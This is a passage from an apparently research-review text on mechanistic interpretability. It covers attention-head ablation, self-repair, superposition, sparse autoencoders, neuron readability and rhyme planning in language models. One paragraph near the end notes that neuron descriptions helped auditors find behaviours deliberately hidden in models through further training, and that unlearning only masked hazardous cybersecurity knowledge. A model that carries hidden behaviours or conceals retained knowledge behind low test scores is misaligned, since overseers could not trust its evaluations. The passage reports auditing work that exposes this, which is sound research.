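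Nam and colleagues also tried to separate the heads that serve different forms of the same task. They trained some gates to disable tasks posed as instructions while preserving the same tasks posed through examples, and others to do the reverse, then tested the gates on a task they had held back. In one test, gates trained to disable instructed tasks cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at forming plurals from 98% to zero when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92% when it gave examples. The reverse gates were less selective, cutting accuracy to zero with examples but also to 21% with an instruction. The results suggest that the model relies on at least partly different heads to form plurals from instructions and from examples, so forming plurals isn't a single ability.

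Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, linked heads to abilities without removing any. They used probing, which usually means training a simple classifier on a model's internal values, to find the heads that best predicted five broad abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. The method identified the right ability with over 70% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also used it to choose data for further training, which improved benchmark scores by 1 to 1.5 points over an established selection method. However, a head's output may show that a prompt is about maths even if the head doesn't help solve it, so probing gives weaker evidence than removal that an ability depends on a head.

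### Two heads that each look useless

Removal can also miss important heads. Suppose that heads A and B both supply a fact that a task requires, and either one is enough. The model's accuracy is 90% with both heads, 90% without A, 90% without B and 20% without either. The interaction between them is

loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B) = 70 − 0 − 0 = 70 points

If an ability fails only when heads A and B are both removed, a search that removes one head at a time gives both a score of zero. A greedy search would find B only if it had already removed A for some other reason. Compressed sensing would need a run that removed both. If each head is missing from two of 100 runs, the chance that they share a run is about 4%, and even then the other heads missing from that run would be equally plausible causes of the failure.

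In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The difference between the scores of the right and wrong names is originally 2.57. Removing the circuit's three name movers changes it by only 0.28, because the eight backup name movers make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

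Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model is guaranteed to tell an inactive backup from an irrelevant head. Their method therefore measures each head twice:

score(u) = effect of removing u after removing S − effect of removing u alone

where S is the set of main heads. In the example with A and B, taking A as S gives B a score of 70 − 0 = 70. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to supply S, so this helps to complete a circuit that is already partly known. It wouldn't find A and B in the first place.

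This compensation is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in whole layers. When they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise explain the effect.

### How self-repair works

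In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran models on ordinary text and replaced individual heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text. They compared the resulting change in the correct next token's score with the head's direct effect, which is the amount its original output adds to that score. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. For some tokens it more than made up for the loss, so the score rose when the head's output was replaced.

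Some of this repair involves no backup heads at all. Before a model calculates its final scores, normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller. Dividing by a smaller number S′ then makes everything that remains larger:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. Rescaling alone therefore offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

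Another mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. If a head raises a word's score by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the score falls by only 0.3. The neurons that do this vary between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that the residual stream may contain a sign that a task, such as copying a name, still needs doing. The first suitable head copies the name and clears the sign. If that head is missing, the sign stays, and a later head does the copying. They regard this as speculative and note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way.

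Self-repair makes it hard to conclude anything when removing a head doesn't change performance. Large drops are less affected, and Rushing and Nanda still expect most circuit studies to find the important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest.

### Damage from the removal itself

A large drop can also mislead because some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar values that zeroing produces. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing can distort the size of the residual stream more than other replacements do. Bair and colleagues checked for this by replacing the maths heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Llama 3.1 8B then lost 36.3 points on GSM8K instead of 40.6, so zeroing explains little of that drop. They did not report the same check for rhyming.

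The code used to remove heads can also remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined an existing program that was supposed to zero one head of GPT-2 small at a time. It instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so each slice contained part of every head's output. On a task of repeating four words, the program's scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and the two sets of scores shared none of their top five heads.

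With the code corrected, removing the top five heads affected the copying task far more than removing random sets of five. It was much less clear that these heads were specific to copying. The difference between their effects on copying and on addition was not statistically significant, and it shrank when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. She had to measure the probability of the correct answer because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further. The same limit affects comparisons between models in the study by Bair and colleagues. Without its rhyming heads, Llama 3.2 1B got only 8.9% of the rhymes right, so its accuracy could hardly fall further.

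### Parts that do better than the whole

If some heads interfere with a task, part of a model might do better than the whole model. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) report many such cases in *When Parts are Greater Than Sums*. They gave three models eight classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with three or four worked examples in each prompt. A model's final scores are the sum of its components' contributions, so they could check which answer each component would give by itself.

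In Llama 2 7B, the best component for each task was right 66.6% of the time on average, compared with 61.2% for the full model. The worst component was right 24.5% of the time, below the 41.7% expected from guessing. More than a quarter of the components gave the same answer to every question in a task.

These averages overstate how well the best components perform, because Chang and colleagues chose them using the same questions on which they report the scores. A fairer test is to choose a component on one dataset and try it on another. In Llama 2 7B, the component that did best on film reviews reached 94.9% on reviews of businesses, while the full model reached 84.7%. In Mistral 7B, the full model did slightly better than the component.

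Small changes to the wording of a prompt affected the full model much more than its components. Llama 2 7B sorted news stories by topic with 39% accuracy using one template and 89% using a slightly different one. Even with the worse template, some components were more than 70% accurate. Finding a component that favours the right answers therefore doesn't show that the model will succeed at the task.

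However, each component depends on everything that earlier layers have computed, so one that scores 90% is not a self-contained classifier. The tasks also have one-word answers, which makes it possible to read a decision from a single component's contribution, and no comparable test exists for a poem.

Chang and colleagues used their findings to improve the models by learning a weight for each component from 24 labelled examples, so that useful components counted for more in the final scores. Llama 2 7B's average accuracy was 6.0 points higher with this method than with the same 24 examples in its prompt.

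## Whether heads are stable and meaningful units

If removing a head damages a model's arithmetic, calling it an arithmetic head implies that it will play the same part in untested sums. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether such labels are reliable in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. For each model and kind of question, Quirke looked for up to five heads whose removal damaged performance on that kind more than on the others, and found a clearly selective set in 13 of 18 cases.

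### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke then put the selected heads through further tests. The table shows what happened in Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly on questions about clock times.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Remove the five selected heads | The right answer became about 6.5 times less likely |
| Decodable | Use a simple classifier to tell the kind of question from the output of the selected heads | 77% to 91% accuracy across the kinds of question |
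| Reversible | Remove the leading head, L0H0, then put its original output back at the prompt's tokens | This repaired 82% of the damage |
| Transferable | Move L0H0's output from an addition question to a subtraction question | The effect was no larger than in a control |

The last test is the most relevant to forecasting, because a forecast concerns prompts that nobody has studied. Suppose one question asks for the time two hours after 3:00, and another asks for the time two hours before 3:00. If L0H0's output carries the instruction to add, moving that output from the first question to the second should shift the model's answer from 1:00 towards 5:00.

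The head's output evidently affected something broader than the choice between adding and subtracting. Moving it made the answer to the addition question about 3.4 times more likely (its log-probability rose by 1.209), but the corresponding rise was 1.338 when Quirke moved the output between questions that asked for the same operation. Other answers became more likely too.

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth. In Llama 3 8B, restoring L0H5 repaired all the damage to performance on questions about digits, but moving its output to a question about a different property changed the relevant log-probability by only 0.001. Moving L8H11's output between comparison questions shifted the answer in the wrong direction.

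These results do not prove that the heads carry no reusable instruction. Quirke ran the transfer test with full controls for only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions of each kind. Quirke also gives no confidence intervals for this part of the study. Backup heads could also hide an effect.

Quirke did check that this general approach can detect a reusable state. He used a function vector, the kind of task vector that Todd and colleagues built from several heads. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, possibly because overriding an instruction is harder than supplying a missing one. An override did work in a tiny model that he trained to add and subtract, but only in one of three training runs.

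He also tried two-step calculations, such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly separated the two operations, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%.

### The same head in another copy of the model

Training usually starts from random weights. Models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights perform about equally well, but they may not contain the same heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by repeatedly training 26 configurations. They trained each model with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each 12-layer model, the size of GPT-2 small, five times.

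Head 3 in one copy need not correspond to head 3 in another, so each head has to be matched with its closest counterpart. Bali and colleagues ran 100 prompts through every copy and recorded each head's attention weights. For head h in one copy and head k in the same layer of another, the similarity is

s(h, k) = average over prompts p of cos(A_h(p), A_k(p))

where A_h(p) is the list of all head h's attention weights on prompt p, and cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths. The head's stability is

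S(h) = average over the other copies of the highest s(h, k) in that copy

In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Larger models had a deeper dip. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, and many of the best matches for middle-layer heads then came from neighbouring layers.

A score of 0.70 can overstate how similar two heads are. Attention weights are never negative, so two heads that both attend mostly to the first token will score highly whatever else they do. For example, weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.985, although the heads treat the other two tokens differently. The measure also doesn't cover what a head copies, so it could miss differences between heads that attend to the same tokens.

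Bali and colleagues found several factors associated with low stability, but they did not establish why stability is lowest in the middle layers. Middle-layer heads differ most from the other heads in their own layer. A head in an early layer may therefore match well partly because the other copy has several similar heads that it could match. Stability was also lower in layers with larger query weights, and it fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

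Bali and colleagues also repeated the training with AdamW, a version of the Adam training algorithm that applies weight decay separately from its other updates. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while the models' error on text hardly changed. Growth in the weights therefore probably causes some of the instability. Developers commonly train large language models with AdamW, so the heads in those models may be more stable than the results with plain Adam suggest.

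Unstable heads also contribute to the model's predictions. In later layers, removing them tended to raise perplexity more than removing stable heads, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream varied much less between copies of the model than the heads did. Bali and colleagues had to use a different similarity measure for it, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the result is consistent with models reaching similar internal states through different heads.

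Some types of head recur across models, such as the successor heads that Gould and colleagues found in three model families. But researchers can't simply apply a list of heads from one copy of a model to another, even when both copies have the same abilities. The largest model in this study has only 124 million parameters, and nobody could afford to train 50 copies of a frontier model to check whether the same is true at that scale.

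### Features that share the same space

A head may be hard to label simply in part because it is the wrong unit to label. Researchers call a direction in a model's internal activity a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a model can store more features than that if they overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small networks built for the purpose.

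Three features can share two numbers, for instance:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means taking the dot product of its direction with the current vector and replacing any negative result with zero. If only f₁ is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If f₁ and f₂ are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the features can still be identified, but the signal is weaker. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

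Superposition also makes individual neurons hard to describe. In this example, the first number goes up for f₁ and down for the other two features. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Two features in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) would both activate the first neuron, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

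Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to find features automatically. For an internal vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b and c are learned vectors. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most of the entries in f at zero. The list f is longer than x, so each entry can specialise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B with eight times as many features as the model's vectors have numbers, or 32,768.

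A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Researchers can then follow a computation from feature to feature instead of through thousands of overlapping neurons. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic applied the idea of learned features to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, assuming that concepts correspond to directions and that the model stores them in superposition.

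### Doubts about learned features

Learned features describe an imperfect substitute for the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) mentions an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. The modified model did no better than GPT-4 would have done after 10% of its training, so the autoencoder evidently missed something important.

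The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. A larger autoencoder tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme case, it could give each training example its own feature, which would reproduce the data without explaining anything. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview, adds that different teams have produced different maps of the same model. Features also often turned out to be vaguer than their labels. For example, a supposed "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no clear connection to religion.

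Tests on randomly initialised transformers raise another doubt. Such a model has learned nothing, so its features can't reflect learned computation, yet the usual summary scores for autoencoders often fail to distinguish them from features that do. This may be because the text itself has many overlapping features, which random layers largely preserve. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learning, but these tests are a reason to compare any score with the score for an untrained model.

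Even perfect features might not describe a model completely. The hope that they would depends on the idea that a model's entire computation consists of features that each stand for one understandable thing. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that the basic variables of that computation could fail to match any concept people would recognise.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activity they produce. Braun and colleagues, who developed the latest version at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

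W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. When the matrix receives a vector x, the first piece contributes (v₁ · x) u₁. In other words, it detects one direction and writes another. The pieces add up to the original weights, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activity.

Many such sums are possible. The method looks for one in which the model needs few pieces at any given token and can work without any combination of the others. The second condition matters because two pieces may cancel out. If one adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, and someone who tested only that removal would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Braun and colleagues therefore search during training for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces, and adjust the decomposition so that the model still works after that removal.

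They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 pieces, and an average of 205 (2.1%) were needed at each token. Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. For example, one piece of a key matrix responds to line breaks and the ends of texts, and another responds to the word "it". When the researchers allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use did not grow, so the method seems to avoid the splitting that affects autoencoders.

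The model's six heads per layer did not mark natural boundaries. Most pieces of the query and key matrices had some weight in every head of their layer. This is only weak evidence that the heads work together, but Braun and colleagues also traced particular behaviours, including attention to the previous token, and found that each was spread across several heads. In this model, "previous-token head" would at best partly describe any one head.

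The decomposition is still a rough account of what the model does. When the researchers weighted every piece by its estimated importance, the model's error on text rose from 2.71 to 2.99, a level it had reached after 9.4% of its training. A 20-step search for a damaging combination moved the output probabilities moderately far from the original, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83. A 160-step search raised this to 25.3. Because the result depends so much on the length of the search, there is some doubt about which pieces the model needs, although Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable.

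### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need new units such as autoencoder features. Each neuron in an MLP multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, neurons did as well as autoencoder features.

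Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit's neurons active, and ∅ is the model with all the neurons replaced by their averages. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing just those neurons eliminated nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to the preference. The model has 458,752 neurons, although the study counts a neuron separately at each token position. In another task, which required finding the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer.

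The circuits contain no attention heads, and all the heads stayed active throughout, so the circuits show what the neurons add but not how information about the subject reaches the verb. Subject-verb agreement is also a small, regular task, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that neuron circuits can vary a good deal between examples.

### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had given up on neurons because they misread the early evidence. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

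His best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pointed flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. He attributes most other puzzling neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

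The blog thezvi quotes his preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative can count as two poles with one main job each.

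As the blog also stresses, these figures don't establish that the share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90%, because the models and criteria differ. GPT-2 XL allows a somewhat closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model to have one main meaning. The model has not changed since 2023, so better tools and a different standard must explain the increase.

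In comments quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's standard for saying a neuron has one meaning was too loose, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He also worried that people who understand some of what a neuron does can't be sure they have found everything it does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in something quite different when another neuron is also active.

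Nanda has a point about the definition, since a broad enough description can unite almost any set of examples. A fairer test is whether someone could predict new examples from the description. "V-shapes" does well because it covers foxes and flames as well as cats and cars, but nobody would guess "do it yourself" from "iy". A neuron's training history may explain why its meanings belong together without making them easier to predict.

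In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. They tested descriptions partly by using them to predict when neurons would fire. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use connected with tornadoes, which someone who knew only its main use would miss.

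*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of two replies later that month, examined how many neurons a model needs at each token. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of one Qwen model, which raised its error by 2.9%. The reply allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have neater neurons, but explaining a single token involves more of them.

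*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is more favourable to Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. An existing automated description of the neuron did not mention John.

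### What readable parts would add to a forecast

If Cammarata's estimates are right, researchers could usefully describe nearly every neuron in a model. These descriptions would form a much better inventory than a list of head roles, and researchers could search it for the components of an ability before running any test. The inventory would be less reliable for showing that an ability is absent. If 3% of neurons remained unexplained and were scattered at random, a circuit of 200 neurons would contain six of them on average, and only about one such circuit in 440 would contain none.

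Descriptions of single neurons also leave out how they combine. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can test Nanda's worry about combinations by checking every pair. A description of a neuron's main job also doesn't include how often the neuron succeeds at it. A neuron that promotes rhyming words could contribute to a good couplet or be outweighed by a neuron that promotes a more common word, and we can't tell which from a description without exact strengths. The same problem affects factual knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons are individually understandable.

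There is some evidence of how informative the descriptions are in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models through further training.

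Readable neurons may be most useful where a test score is misleading. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, then check that it fails a test on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models after such methods had been used to target their cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. Someone forecasting the models' abilities from the low scores alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

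## From rhyming to writing a sonnet

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and fit the sentence. A model could improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" before starting the line and write towards it. A Shakespearean sonnet has seven pairs of rhyming lines, so a model writing one has to solve this problem seven times while also handling metre, length and argument.

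### A plan at the line break

The Anthropic researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a kind of transcoder (the trained substitute from the previous section) whose features can write to several later layers. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found active features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both. Several words later, the features for these endings raised the score of "rabbit".

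The researchers then suppressed the two candidates and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break. When they injected a planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, injecting "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the injected word evidently overrode the rhyme.

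The plan also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. With those features suppressed, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

This is strong evidence in the poems where it worked, because changing the features changed what the model wrote. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, so nobody else can reproduce it.

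### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" immediately and write it after "is". This is forward planning if the representation causes the model to write "Austin", but it isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

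Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model needs some information about "accountant" before it writes the article. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the models wrote the article, and setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". These models can therefore work backward from a planned word to choose an earlier one, at least when the two are adjacent.

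Couplets gave a different result. The models completed couplets from 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen3 model. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". Hanna and Ameisen then traced the circuits behind up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In one, the 14-billion-parameter model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

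The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. About halfway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's ending. Attention carries the features for the sound "-ayed" from there to the current position, and these sound features stay active until they raise the score of "laid".

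To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up the features for a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influence a word that comes much later. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model supply a new last word while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the altered line had been chosen to lead up to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more common there, but it was about equally common after both.

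They did find some planning over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active just before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". But even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned a whole line around its rhyme.

### The same question in other models

Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found signs of planning in all of them. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output in a chosen direction. To change a rhyme from family 1 (words like "brick") to family 2 (words like "pain"), the vector was

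v = 1.5 × (average x for lines ending in family 2 − average x for lines ending in family 1)

where x is the residual stream at one layer and one position near the end of the first line. They added v at a single token and let the model write the second line. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In all but the weakest rhymers, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards the new family, it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring".

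To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Nothing in "And stood for years, enduring every" requires a rhyme with "brick", yet all the models supplied words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. The second lines must therefore have contained some preparation for their endings.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether the line break itself carries the rhyme, as it seemed to in Claude. They used activation patching on pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the vector at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and checked whether the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that did when they replaced the vectors at every layer.

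| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Replacing its vector at the rhyme word worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, about where replacing the vector at the line break began to work. Information about the rhyme had evidently moved from the rhyme word to the line break.

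Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect, so a search that tested heads individually would have missed all five. Replacing all five together produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best layer. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to be sampling error.

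They also trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the line break. These classifiers worked well in the largest Qwen and Llama models too, even though replacing that vector had almost no effect on the rhyme. The vector contains information about the rhyme in those models, but they don't use it for rhyming, so the classifiers alone would have wrongly suggested that the models were using a plan made at the line break.

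Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the Anthropic test on four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters, using public transcoders. The intervention at the line break had a strong effect, but on the first word of the next line rather than the rhyme word. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, the next line began with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in a rhyme with "about" from the previous line.

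Jacopin's choice of measure nearly hid this. The number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around", the injected word, rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But "around" counted as a rhyme for itself, and many of those lines began with it and ended with it or a rhyme. When he counted only lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero.

He also tried a test that needs no transcoder. Like Ma and Rui, he took pairs of poems that differed only in the word to rhyme with and moved the whole vector at the line break from one poem to the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. The test could have detected an effect on as few as 1.4% of lines.

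### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a plan. To rhyme, any model must carry the sound of the first line's last word into the second line. Changing that word's vector will change the rhyme even in a model that improvises, because a head that attends to the word later will pick up the altered sound. Maar and colleagues count a representation of the rhyme sound at the last word as forward planning. Ma and Rui are interested in its transfer to the line break, which is closer to what the Anthropic researchers reported. The two studies mostly agree on the facts. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

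The tests for backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. This steering might produce the rhyme after almost any line, in which case the test would miss a small amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even slight preparation. A phrase such as "in the" just before "night" might be enough to pass it. Hanna and Ameisen also found short-range preparation of this kind. Both results would follow if models mostly prepare for a rhyme in the last few words of a line.

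Size explains some of the differences but not all. Jacopin tested only small models and accepts that planning might appear in larger ones. However, Gemma 2 9B relied on the line break, while the larger Llama 3.1 70B did not. The way models divide text into tokens doesn't explain the differences either. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the following line break as one token, while Gemma treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also use two tokens, like Gemma 3 27B, and show no effect.

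The choice of tool probably matters less than it appears. Ma and Rui used steering vectors to repeat their comparison of the three largest models and got the same pattern. Jacopin also got consistent results from transcoder tests and from replacing vectors directly. His method of finding features could matter more, because he searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, while the Anthropic researchers worked backwards from a finished line. His search could miss a plan in some less direct form, though replacing the entire vector would be less likely to miss it.

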